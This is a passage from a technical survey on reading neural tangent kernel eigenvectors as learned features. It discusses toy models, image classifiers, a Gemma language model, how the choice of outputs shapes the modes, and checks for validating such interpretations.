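| 91.9% | 3 | 4.63 of 6 | 2.30 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |
| 67.0% | 4 | 5.45 of 8 | 3.43 of 8 | 4.36 of 8 |

(Lin gives the size of the leading group as n + 1 modes for n key frequencies. An overlap of 7.34 needs at least eight modes, so the correct number is probably 2n + 1.)

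In the unembedding, the match falls from nearly the maximum in the most accurate run to just over half the maximum in the least accurate one. We would expect this if the modes reflect what the network has learned, but there were only four runs. The runs also generally did not develop sharp gaps in their spectra, so someone who didn't already know the number of key frequencies could not have used the gaps to decide how many modes to keep. Lin suspects that training had not yet converged.

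The traced kernel would have given the same modes for the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix, whose kernels are separable, but not necessarily for the MLP's input matrix.

### Toy Models of Superposition

The autoencoder comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has hidden units by giving them overlapping directions. The autoencoder receives 50 numbers, compresses them into a smaller hidden layer and tries to reproduce them:

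f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies the squared error of output i by an importance of 0.8ⁱ, which gives the most weight to errors in reproducing the first few numbers. Lin trained versions with 10 or 40 hidden units on 500 inputs.

Each output of this network corresponds to one known feature, so Lin kept all the outputs and used the full kernel, which has 25,000 rows. Its spectrum had two sharp drops. One came where the number of eigenvalues equalled the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the other came after 50, the total number of features. Lin also measured the number of reconstructed features independently, by counting the diagonal entries of WᵀW above 0.75, and in each case this count equalled the size of one of the two groups of eigenvalues.

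To compare the modes with the features, Lin represented each feature i by a vector of 25,000 entries, with the values of xᵢ in the block for output i and zeros elsewhere. Lin also multiplied the gradient of each output by the output's importance raised to the power β/2. The theoretically recommended value, β = 1, builds the weights of the loss into the kernel, but with it the leading modes matched only the most important features. When β was 0.3, they matched nearly all 50 features, almost one to one.

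The difference comes from how strongly β suppresses the later outputs. The kernel block of the fiftieth output has about 0.00002 times the weight of the first output's block when β = 1, and about 0.04 times when β = 0.3. Lin tried several values of β and interprets the result as a sign that the kernel contains the less important features but gives them little weight. Since β = 0.3 has no theoretical justification, the near-perfect match shows that the kernel contains the features, but not that they dominate the kernel that governs training. Changing β also changed which features the leading modes matched, and this sweep is the closest Lin comes to testing one network under several output representations.

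The zeros in the feature vectors make a match easier to obtain when the inputs are dense. A mode that is constant in the block for output i and zero elsewhere contains no information about how xᵢ varies, but its cosine similarity with the feature vector is about 0.72 when S = 0.3, compared with 0.27 when S = 0.9. The one-to-one match is therefore stronger evidence in the sparse networks than in the dense one, where it may mostly show that each mode belongs to a single output.

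### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

There is no list of correct features for image classifiers, so researchers have turned the modes into pictures and judged them by eye. Two papers from 2022 did this to study adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used infinite-width kernels, not those of trained networks. For CIFAR-10 they kept only cars and planes, so a single output was enough. They defined the feature of mode i as its contribution to the prediction of kernel regression:

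fᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) (vᵢ · y)

where vᵢ(x) is the mode extended to a new image and y is the vector of labels. To picture a feature, they plotted how it responds to each pixel of a given image. For a photograph of a car, the first five features looked similar across seven architectures. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges.

They then used each feature on its own as a classifier, with and without an adversarial attack. Features with large eigenvalues tended to survive the attack. Many with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label correctly on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked random to people. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) gives a proof that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

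Tsilivis and Kempe repeated the test on the ten MNIST digits, where the output representation limits how accurately a single feature can classify. The product vᵢ · y becomes a fixed list of ten numbers, one per digit, and vᵢ(x) multiplies the whole list. The highest output is then always one of two digits, depending on the sign of vᵢ(x), so a single feature can classify at most about 20% of a balanced set correctly, no matter how informative it is.

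In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, then computed the per-class kernel of the "dog" logit on 500 training images. Each mode u of this kernel corresponds to the direction Jᵀu in parameter space, where the rows of J are the gradients of that logit. They searched for an image whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible along this direction, and another whose gradient pointed the opposite way. The search maximises or minimises the extended mode divided by the length of the image's gradient, so it does not favour images merely because their gradients are large.

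The top four modes of three kernels were visualised as images. At initialisation, the images looked like pure noise. After ordinary training, they showed some edges of objects but were largely uninterpretable. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, the modes clearly resembled different classes, even though the kernel came from the "dog" logit alone.

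For the other statistics in the paper, Loo and colleagues average the per-class kernels. They do not picture the modes of this averaged kernel, but they report that the eigenvectors for other classes "looked very similar". This visual impression is the closest either image paper comes to comparing output choices, and Loo and colleagues' measurements give some reason for caution about it. Adversarial training lowered kernel specialisation, the tendency of each logit's kernel to align with its own class, so the modes of different logits may well be alike in the adversarially trained network. Ordinary training left the kernels more specialised, so the pictures from that network may look alike mainly because they are hard to interpret. Measuring the overlap between the leading subspaces of different logits would be a better test.

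## How is the choice made for a language model's vocabulary?

A language model has one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Lin studied Gemma-3-270M on 1,024 inputs. The model has 262,144 tokens, so the full kernel would have 268 million rows and take up about 288 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. But the model computes all its logits from a final hidden vector of 640 numbers, so a much smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

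### Reducing the kernel to the hidden units

Let U be the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final hidden vector h(x), with d entries, into logits. For the parameters outside U, the formula from the third section gives the kernel block for two inputs as

K(x, x′) = U K_h(x, x′) Uᵀ

where K_h is the kernel of the hidden units.

Let J be the matrix of all hidden-unit gradients, with Nd rows for N inputs. If U acts separately at each input, the logit gradients are UJ and the full kernel is (UJ)(UJ)ᵀ. A product AAᵀ always has the same nonzero eigenvalues as AᵀA, which here is JᵀMJ with M = UᵀU. JᵀMJ also equals (M^½J)ᵀ(M^½J), so the smaller kernel

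K̃ = M^½ K_h M^½

has those eigenvalues too. For Gemma it has 655,360 rows, about 410 times fewer than the full kernel. If q is an eigenvector of K̃ with a nonzero eigenvalue, then U M^−½ q is the corresponding mode of the full kernel and has the same length.

This reduction, which Lin gives, is exact as long as the kernel leaves out the gradients for U itself.

Leaving out M would give the modes of the hidden units instead of those of the logits. Suppose one hidden unit follows a pattern s over the inputs, with eigenvalue 4 in K_h, and another follows t, with eigenvalue 1. If one token's logit depends only on the first unit and nine tokens' logits depend only on the second, all with weight 1, then M has 1 and 9 on its diagonal. The logit kernel then has eigenvalue 4 for s and 9 for t, so the order of the modes reverses. When M has off-diagonal entries, it can also mix the modes.

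M also gives weight to changes that do not affect predictions. If μ is the average row of U, then

M = C μμᵀ + (a matrix for the spread of the rows around μ)

The first term describes the common shift of all logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) notes that the mean logit is μ · h(x). Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured long average rows in models trained with Adam. With averages that long, the first term could make up as much as 40% to 67% of the trace of M, all in a single direction. If Gemma's rows are similar, some of its leading modes may mostly describe the overall level of the logits.

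Lin uses the uncentred M, but replacing it with M − Cμμᵀ removes the common shift with almost no extra computation. Stollenwerk and colleagues make the equivalent change during training by subtracting μ from every row after each step. This keeps the logits from growing too large and leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), centring the log-probabilities gives the same values as centring the logits. A kernel on centred logits therefore depends only on how the parameters affect the predictions.

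### Finding the leading modes without storing the kernel

Even the reduced kernel would take up about 1.7 terabytes, so Lin uses the Lanczos algorithm from the second section. The algorithm works because repeated multiplication by a matrix amplifies its leading modes. If two modes have eigenvalues 10 and 1 and start with equal weight in a vector, five multiplications make the first 100,000 times as large as the second.

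Lanczos iteration starts with one vector and multiplies it by K̃. It removes the part of the result that lies along the earlier vectors, scales the rest to length 1 and repeats with the new vector. After m steps, the m perpendicular vectors define a small m by m version of the kernel. An ordinary solver finds the eigenvectors of this small matrix, and the method converts them back into approximate modes of K̃.

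To multiply a vector by K̃, we multiply it by M^½, then by Jᵀ and J as in the second section, then by M^½ again. Lin uses 50 steps to approximate 25 modes. The 50 vectors take up about 131 megabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes if they had an entry for every token at every input.

The first modes usually converge fastest, and later ones may be less accurate if their eigenvalues are close together. To check a mode q with estimated eigenvalue λ, one can compute the length of K̃q − λq, which is zero for an exact eigenvector.

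### From a mode to one score per input

Each mode of K̃ is a table Q with 1,024 rows and 640 columns, but a feature such as "the next word is a noun" has only one value per input. Lin reduces the table with a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

Q = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a pattern over inputs, each v is a direction in the hidden units, and the squares of the singular values σ add up to 1. An input's score is its entry in σ₁u₁. Converting Q to the full table of 262,144 columns changes neither the singular values nor the patterns over inputs, so the smaller table gives the same scores, up to sign.

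The score includes only the first term. For example, a mode might raise the logits of past-tense verbs on some inputs and those of animal names on others. If the squared singular values are 0.6 and 0.4, the score captures one of these effects and omits 40% of the mode. If the singular values are equal, the decomposition can return any blend of the two effects.

Lin reports that the top singular direction accounted for the majority of every mode. A majority can leave out a large part of a mode, so the size of σ₁² matters for each score. The score also discards v₁, although U M^−½ v₁ would show which tokens the mode raises or lowers.

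One pattern may dominate because of the layer's structure. Lin differentiates with respect to only the MLP's output matrix, one layer at a time. If later layers carry a change in the MLP's output through to the logits in nearly the same way for every input, the kernel for this matrix is nearly separable, as in the third section, and its modes can be chosen to have a single input pattern each. These patterns would be the principal components of the MLP's hidden activations, computed without subtracting the mean. Several modes could also share a pattern but have different tokens, and 25 modes would then provide fewer than 25 distinct scores.

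### Grammar features in Gemma

Lin tested these scores on 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The passages covered eight parts of speech, with 128 passages for each. Lin chose passages where an automatic tagger gave the required part of speech to both the next word in the story and the word the model predicted. The tagger also labeled six other features of the predicted word, such as past tense and plural.

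Lin computed 25 modes at each of Gemma's 18 layers, 450 in total. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) of the residual stream activations, also with 25 directions per layer. For each feature, Lin selected the best mode and its sign on a random half of the passages and measured AUROC on the other half. AUROC is the probability that a random passage with the feature scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

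| Feature of the next word | Best kernel mode | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Infinitive | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel modes did better on 13 of the 14 features and worse only on third person. Their average score over all 14 was 0.888, against 0.854. Lin repeated the test on three more random sets of passages. Across all four sets, the kernel modes did better in 49 of 55 comparisons, and the best modes always came from layers 11 to 17.

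The modes were chosen on separate passages, so their advantage is unlikely to come from lucky selection. But the baseline used the residual stream, while this kernel also depends on the MLP's hidden activations. PCA of those activations would be a more informative comparison, because it would find the same patterns if the kernel were nearly separable.

A mode can also predict grammar by responding to the preceding word. Lin lists the 20 highest-scoring passages for a mode that matches infinitives. Fifteen end in "to", and the other five end in "can", "didn't" or "didn't even". The mode may represent the upcoming verb, the words that require one, or both.

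Lin names several limits. The model and dataset are small, the stories are simple, and the experiment covers only one type of weight matrix, one layer at a time. The results are also correlations, because Lin did not change the model along a mode to see whether its behaviour changed. The experiment used only the full logit kernel, so it doesn't show whether the same features would appear with another choice of outputs.

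### What do cheaper choices keep?

The reduction makes the alternatives comparable, because each one replaces M with a different weight on the hidden units. In the table, e is a token's row of U, and S(x) is the softmax covariance.

| Outputs | Weight on the hidden units | Rows for N inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | UᵀU | Nd |
| Logits minus their mean | UᵀU − Cμμᵀ | Nd |
| Fisher-weighted logits | UᵀS(x)U | Nd |
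| Sum of all logits, divided by √C | Cμμᵀ | N |
| Logits of k chosen words | eeᵀ, summed over those words | Nk |
| Logit of the correct token | eeᵀ for that token | N |

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* uses summed logits to choose training data for two language models with eight billion parameters, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Its method, NTK-Selector, starts with 1,000 examples from a field such as medicine or law and selects 9,000 more from 1.8 million general examples. It first narrows the candidates by comparing hidden activations, then ranks those that remain by their average kernel value with the 1,000 examples.

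After fine-tuning on data chosen by NTK-Selector, Llama averaged 76.6 on eight tasks, compared with 74.3 for random selection and 73.9 for selection by loss gradients. Qwen averaged 78.6, 72.9 and 76.1, respectively. NTK-Selector first narrows the candidates by their activations, so the comparison with loss gradients does not isolate the effect of the choice of output.

The paper justifies the sum by extending the pNTK argument of Mohamadi and colleagues to trained models. It assumes that the rows of U are independent random vectors with mean zero, and that K_h(x, x′) is close to a multiple of the identity, apart from a few special directions. Under these assumptions, the terms that pair different logits nearly cancel. If K_h is exactly a multiple of the identity, their sum is typically about √(2/d) times the sum of the diagonal terms, where d is the number of hidden units, or about 2% for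 d = 4,096.

Measurements of other trained models contradict the assumption about the rows, which makes it doubtful for Llama and Qwen. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that μ was 63% to 82% as long as a typical row, whereas with 50,000 independent rows it would be about 0.45% as long. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.518 between unembedding rows and their mean, where independent rows would give about 0.0045.

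The paper also measured a similarity below 0.02 between the gradients of different logits. With 50,000 logits, that is not small enough to ignore the cross terms. There are 49,999 of them for every diagonal term, so an average similarity of just 0.00002 would make their total as large as the diagonal total. Even when each cross term is small, their total depends on how much the positive and negative terms cancel.

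The paper partly supports its assumption with neural collapse, in which the rows of the last layer spread out symmetrically. But in the ideal symmetric arrangement the rows sum to zero, which would make the summed kernel zero for all layers before U.

A large μ can leave the ranking of the training data intact. If every K_h(x, x′) were a multiple of the identity, the summed and traced kernels would be proportional for these layers and would rank the data identically. But the paper cites evidence that a few directions dominate in trained language models, and the summed kernel depends on how those directions align with μ.

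NTK-Selector is especially vulnerable to this problem because it differentiates only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the attention and MLP layers for fine-tuning. It omits the gradient for U, which would add a term that does not depend on μ. Subtracting μ from every row of U would not change the model's predictions, but it would make every entry of this kernel zero. The method's good results therefore do not show that the summed kernel approximates the traced one. They may come from the activations entering each layer, which are a factor in the gradient for any choice of outputs.

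### Random signs instead of a sum

Multiplying each logit by a random sign before adding them takes the same compute as an ordinary sum. If v is the vector of signs, the kernel of v · f equals the traced kernel on average, whatever the rows of U are, for the same reason as the random directions in the second section. Subtracting the mean of v from each of its entries also removes the shift common to all logits.

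Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, use random signs to estimate the trace of the full kernel for Llama 2 models of various sizes, which they trained on short stories. Ten sign vectors per training step gave an error of about 23%, and averaging over 50 steps reduced it to about 3.3%. They needed the trace for a measure they call spectral position:

‖loss gradient‖² / (‖residual‖² × trace of K)

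This is a weighted average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by the trace. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the residual along its mode. A value near 1 means that one dominant mode drives learning, and a value near 0 means that modes with small eigenvalues do.

Spectral position fell during training, and larger models reached lower values. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that larger models achieve a lower loss because they can keep learning from weaker modes. If so, the leading modes late in training may have little to do with what a model is still learning, though they may include features it learned earlier.

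The choice of outputs could explain part of the fall in spectral position. The trace includes the common shift of the logits, but the residual has no component along that shift because its entries sum to zero. If Adam makes μ longer during training, the trace grows and spectral position falls, even if the rest of the kernel stays the same. Repeating the measurement with centred sign vectors would separate this effect from changes in the rest of the kernel.

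### A few words, or only the correct one

When a task has only a few possible answers, the kernel can leave out the rest of the vocabulary. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) turned classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions for the language model RoBERTa-base. To classify a film review, for example, the model fills in the last word of "It was …", and the kernel uses only the logits of "great" and "terrible". If the loss compares only these two words, it depends only on the difference between their logits, so an N by N kernel is enough.

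With 16 or 64 examples per class, kernel regression consistently performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of 14 tasks. With 64 examples, it reached 89.2% on one set of film reviews, against 89.7% for fine-tuning, but only 77.8% on a task of sorting questions by type, against 93.2%. Malladi and colleagues attribute this failure to an uninformative prompt, which consisted of a single colon.

Malladi and colleagues also tried a new classification layer without a prompt. The gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been only 3 points with label words. This comparison changes both the input and the outputs, so it does not isolate the effect of the label words. They tested the kernel's predictions but did not test its eigenvectors.

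A small subset of the vocabulary is useful when the question determines which words matter, but it can miss features that affect other tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues built an explicit kernel from 40 vocabulary entries at 256 positions, which has at most 10,240 rows. This kernel gives exact eigenvalues for those 40 logits, but not for the whole vocabulary.

The logit of the correct token gives one gradient per input and needs no fixed list of words. But this logit compares different outputs at different inputs, so a mode can group passages because their next tokens have similar rows in U. It also keeps the common shift, because every row contains μ. The margin from the sixth section removes that shift.

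## When can a mode be read as a learned function?

A mode with a large eigenvalue is a function that the network could learn quickly from its current weights. The trained network's output may not contain this function, and the network may not compute and use it internally. For example, waves in a − b are among the leading modes in Lin's MLP for modular addition, but the output weights cancel them.

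These differences can be missed because the word "feature" has more than one meaning. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that interpretability researchers use it for parts of a network that correspond to human concepts, while theorists say a network learns features whenever its kernel changes during training. The paper describes the theorists' definition as mathematically precise but notes that it "offers limited interpretability".

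### What a large eigenvalue shows

The link between eigenvalues and learning speed partly holds in networks whose kernels change. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) computed the modes of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 images. They then trained the networks to predict the sign of a single mode instead of the image labels. Modes with smaller eigenvalues gave lower validation accuracy, and a ResNet18 took longer to fit them. The eigenvalues ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty but did not predict the networks' accuracy. Models with a frozen kernel generalised much better on these tasks than the networks.

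The kernel also has to match the loss. Suppose that the loss is ½ eᵀMe, where e lists the errors and the matrix M sets how much each combination of errors counts. The errors then follow

de/dt = −η K M e

If Mv = 0 for some mode v of K, the error along v never changes, however large v's eigenvalue is. This can happen in the proton fits of Chiefa and colleagues, because each measurement depends on a weighted average of the unknown function, and some changes to the function leave every average unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the softmax covariance S replaces M. The modes of the loss-gradient kernel are even harder to read as output functions, because the labels can flip their signs.

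### Expanding the trained outputs in modes

To test whether the output contains a mode, one can write the outputs as a sum of modes. Let f be the list of trained outputs on the dataset, and let v₁, v₂, … be the modes, each of length 1. The share of f in the first k modes is

E(k) = [(v₁ · f)² + … + (v_k · f)²] / ‖f‖²

For example, suppose the first three eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1, and f = 3v₂ + 4v₃. The first mode then accounts for none of the output, the second for 36% and the third for 64%.

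The modes form a basis, so together they always account for 100%. The result is informative only if a small number k of the N modes account for much more than k/N, the average share for k random directions.

It is usually better to expand the change in the outputs since initialisation. Training cannot move the outputs along modes with eigenvalue zero, so any component that the random initial weights produce along these modes remains in the trained outputs. For a classifier, one should also subtract the mean logit at each input, which does not affect the predictions.

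The outputs being expanded must match the kernel. Modes of the full kernel can expand the list of all logits, while modes of the summed kernel can expand only the sum of the logits. Modes of the traced kernel can expand each logit separately, which gives C coefficients per mode. These coefficients show which logits contain the mode's pattern, so they partly make up for the information that the trace discards.

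Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, used this expansion on networks with one output. In their main experiment, a network took the two coordinates of a point as input and learned to reproduce the Mona Lisa from 10,000 sampled points. For almost all of training, the top 20 modes accounted for about 90% of the target, compared with 0.2% for 20 random directions. A few hundred modes accounted for nearly all of the network's output at both the training points and 10,000 test points. At the end of training, about 90% of the remaining error lay outside the top 4,000 modes.

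Individual modes were less stable than these totals. The first few modes clearly resembled the painting after 20,000 steps but resembled it less after 600,000, because each cut in the learning rate had spread the target over more modes. How much a single mode looks like the target therefore depends partly on the training schedule.

If a network fits its training data, its outputs on that data are nearly equal to the labels, so expanding the outputs is almost the same as expanding the labels. Held-out inputs give a better test. Even on held-out inputs, the expansion cannot show how the network computes its output. A network that outputs 3s + 4t might compute s and t separately and then combine them, or compute the whole sum in one hidden unit.

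### A regression case with a known answer

Chiefa and colleagues could compare the modes with the true function because they generated their data from it. They trained an ensemble of 100 small networks and evaluated the function at 50 points. Their reconstruction error is 1 − E(r), computed from r modes with the true function in place of f.

Early in training, adding modes hardly reduced this error. Once the kernel had settled, six or seven modes reconstructed the function well, and the error stayed low for the rest of training. With only four or five modes, the error was larger and kept growing. (According to the plot's caption, four modes are enough, which contradicts the text.) Some of the important modes started with small eigenvalues that grew by a factor of 10 to 100 during training, so keeping only the modes with large initial eigenvalues would have missed part of the function.

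This test shows that the leading modes can express the correct function. To find out what the network learned, one would instead expand the change in its outputs. The difference matters most where there are no data. In a version of the experiment where the networks also received the logarithm of the input, the random initial weights still caused most of the variation between the fitted functions at very small inputs. Expanding the raw outputs would treat this variation as learned.

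### Close eigenvalues fix only a subspace

Suppose a small error E changes the kernel from K to K + E. The error might come from a random projection, a later checkpoint or an approximation to the full kernel. Let δ be the distance from a mode's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of K. One version of the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, bounds the angle θ between the old mode and the new one:

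sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / δ

Here ‖E‖ is the largest eigenvalue of E in absolute value. A perturbation of 0.1 with a gap of 0.5 allows a sine of up to 0.4, or an angle of about 24 degrees. The actual rotation may be smaller. For instance, if K has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and E adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries, the modes rotate by only 11 degrees. With the same perturbation and a gap of 0.01, the bound is 20, which doesn't limit the rotation because a sine can't exceed 1.

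Gaps between eigenvalues can be very small in practice. For the second mode of the MNIST batch that Jacot and colleagues analysed, the error would have to be below 0.00006, or 0.13% of the largest eigenvalue, to guarantee a sine of at most 0.4.

The same bound holds for a group of modes if δ is the smallest distance between an eigenvalue in the group and one outside it. The subspace that the modes span can therefore be stable even when the individual modes are not. If several eigenvalues are exactly equal, only the subspace is well defined. Kopitkov and Indelman measured stability this way and found that the top ten modes at the end of training lay almost entirely within the span of the leading modes from step 20,000, while lower-ranked modes were spread widely over the spectrum from that step.

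### The modes depend on the units of the outputs

Replacing the outputs f with Af, where A is a fixed C by C matrix, changes every block K(x, x′) of the full kernel to A K(x, x′) Aᵀ. Suppose a network predicts a person's height in metres and weight in kilograms, and its kernel has eigenvalue 3 for a pattern in height and 200 for a pattern in weight. If the network predicts height in centimetres instead, the height gradients become 100 times as long and the height eigenvalue rises to 30,000, which reverses the order of the modes even though the predictions are the same.

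If A only rotates the outputs, the eigenvalues stay the same and the full modes rotate with the outputs. The traced kernel does not change, but the per-class kernels generally do.

The learning rates do not depend on the units if the loss still measures the same errors. The matrix M then changes in the opposite way to K, so KM becomes A(KM)A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. This is a good reason to build the loss into the kernel, as the Fisher-weighted kernel does for cross-entropy. But doing so doesn't guarantee the most interpretable modes, as Lin found when weighting the autoencoder's outputs.

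A shift common to all logits can change the modes even more. Suppose we add 10φt(x) to every logit of a ten-class network, where t is any function with length 1 over the dataset and φ is a new parameter equal to zero. The logits don't change, but the full kernel gains a term with eigenvalue 1,000 for the pattern t in all ten logits. If the other eigenvalues are much smaller, t becomes the leading mode, even if it is unrelated to the task and even though cross-entropy training would never change φ. Subtracting the mean logit before differentiating removes the term.

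The scale of the weights matters too. The network

f(x) = a₁b₁ s(x) + a₂b₂ t(x)

has eigenvalues a₁² + b₁² for s and a₂² + b₂² for t, if s and t are perpendicular and have length 1. With all four weights equal to 1, both eigenvalues are 2. Changing a₁ to 10 and b₁ to 0.1 leaves the function the same but raises the eigenvalue of s to 100.01. ReLU networks allow similar rescaling between layers. An eigenvalue therefore cannot measure how much of a function the output contains.

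### Does the final kernel describe the trained function?

The modes of the final kernel would be more informative about the trained function if kernel regression with that kernel reproduced it. Lin notes that this idea is sometimes called the "empirical NTK hypothesis". The evidence for it depends strongly on how the network was trained.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for part of the usual 200 epochs, then froze the kernel and continued training. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from freezing it at the start. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as full training. But the frozen model kept everything the network had already learned, so the kernel only had to provide the remaining improvement. Fort and colleagues also chose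 the stopping point with the lowest test error, which favours the kernel.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified conditions under which the final kernel determines the whole learned function. If the initial weights are small, the kernel's eigenvectors can stop changing while the outputs are still close to zero. After that, the kernel only grows in scale. This growth speeds up training but does not change the path of the outputs, so the network ends at the regression solution for the final kernel.

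They proved this for a simplified model of kernel growth and derived the behaviour in linear networks trained on whitened data, where the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, the kernel aligned with the labels at around step 50, and the loss began to fall at around step 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's predictions well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. On data that are not whitened, the eigenvectors keep changing as the loss falls, and the match gets worse. Ordinary images are not whitened, which limits how far the result applies.

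Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on labels given by the sign of the 400th mode of its initial kernel, then fitted a model from scratch with the final kernel. The final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and close to that of the network. It therefore reproduced the network's failure to generalise, which supports the hypothesis in one respect. But training had aligned the kernel mainly with the labels, so a leading mode that matches the labels may reflect overfitting. On a more natural task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the same kind of change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

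In classification with cross-entropy, the kernel drifts from its infinite-width limit at any finite width. For two classes and unlimited training, *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* proves that some kernel entry moves by at least λ₀/(2n²), where n is the number of training examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on them. This bound is tiny for large datasets. The theorem rules out a description by a fixed initial kernel but does not test the final one. However, in the paper's experiment on six artificial points, the outputs kept growing throughout training. When this happens, regression has no finite targets, and the "final" kernel is the kernel at the time training stopped. Whether the kernel itself grows without limit is an open question.

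Later work partly supports the hypothesis for regression. Chiefa and colleagues refit the data with kernels taken from different stages of training, starting from the outputs of untrained networks. Kernels from late in training led to the correct function faster than ordinary training did, but kernels from early in training did not lead to it.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) draws on a result from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that supports using the average of the initial and final kernels instead. This is compatible with Atanasov and colleagues' result, because when the initial kernel is tiny, the average is about half the final kernel, and the factor of one half cancels in regression.

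The final kernel's leading modes need not be prominent in the trained function, even if regression with that kernel were exact. If the initial outputs are zero, the regression solution is the sum of the contributions vᵢ(x) (vᵢ · y) that Tsilivis and Kempe pictured, where y lists the targets. The eigenvalues cancel, so a mode's contribution depends on its overlap with the targets. One can measure this contribution by removing the mode and seeing how the predictions change. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes a similar procedure, which cuts off the smaller eigenvalues to get increasingly coarse approximations of the learned function.

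### What to check before calling a mode a feature

Five checks would rule out most of the other explanations for a match between a mode and a feature.

| Check | What it can rule out | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on the untrained network | The pattern comes from the architecture and the inputs | Lin, for modular addition; Loo and colleagues, for images |
| Train on shuffled labels | The pattern appears whatever the task is | Not Lin; Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did something similar |
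| Compare with the activations | The pattern is visible without gradients | Lin, for Gemma; Engel and colleagues, for poisoned images |
| Use a second output representation | The pattern depends on the choice of outputs | Lin, only by rescaling the autoencoder's outputs |
| Intervene on the network | The network does not rely on the pattern | Not Lin |

The check on the untrained network showed that the input block in Lin's MLP exists before training, which changed the interpretation of that result. Lin's Gemma experiment has no such comparison, although one could repeat the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights.

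Shuffling the labels keeps the inputs, architecture and training procedure the same but destroys the relation between inputs and labels. A mode that still appears after shuffling isn't specific to the task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used mode labels that were not random but had no obvious meaning, and the kernel still aligned with them. Alignment with the training labels alone therefore doesn't show that a network has found a meaningful feature.

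The activation baseline should use the activations entering the same layer, because a separable kernel has no input patterns that those activations lack. The clearest example of gradients adding something beyond activations is Engel and colleagues' detection of poisoned images, where the last-layer features failed.

To compare output representations, one should compute the kernel for each one on the same network and inputs, then measure the overlap between the kernels' leading subspaces. Similar regression predictions don't show that the modes match, because kernels with different modes can give the same predictions.

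An intervention that moves the parameters to change the outputs along a mode does not show that the network uses that mode, because it works for every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue. Let J be the matrix of output gradients, so that K = JJᵀ. For a mode v with eigenvalue λ, moving the parameters a distance ε along Jᵀv/√λ changes the outputs by ε√λ v, to first order. The effect is therefore larger for modes with larger eigenvalues, whether or not the network uses them.

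A more informative test would be to remove the pattern from the network's hidden activations. For a mode that matches nouns, one could remove the corresponding direction and check whether the model gets worse at predicting nouns but not other words. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any removal.
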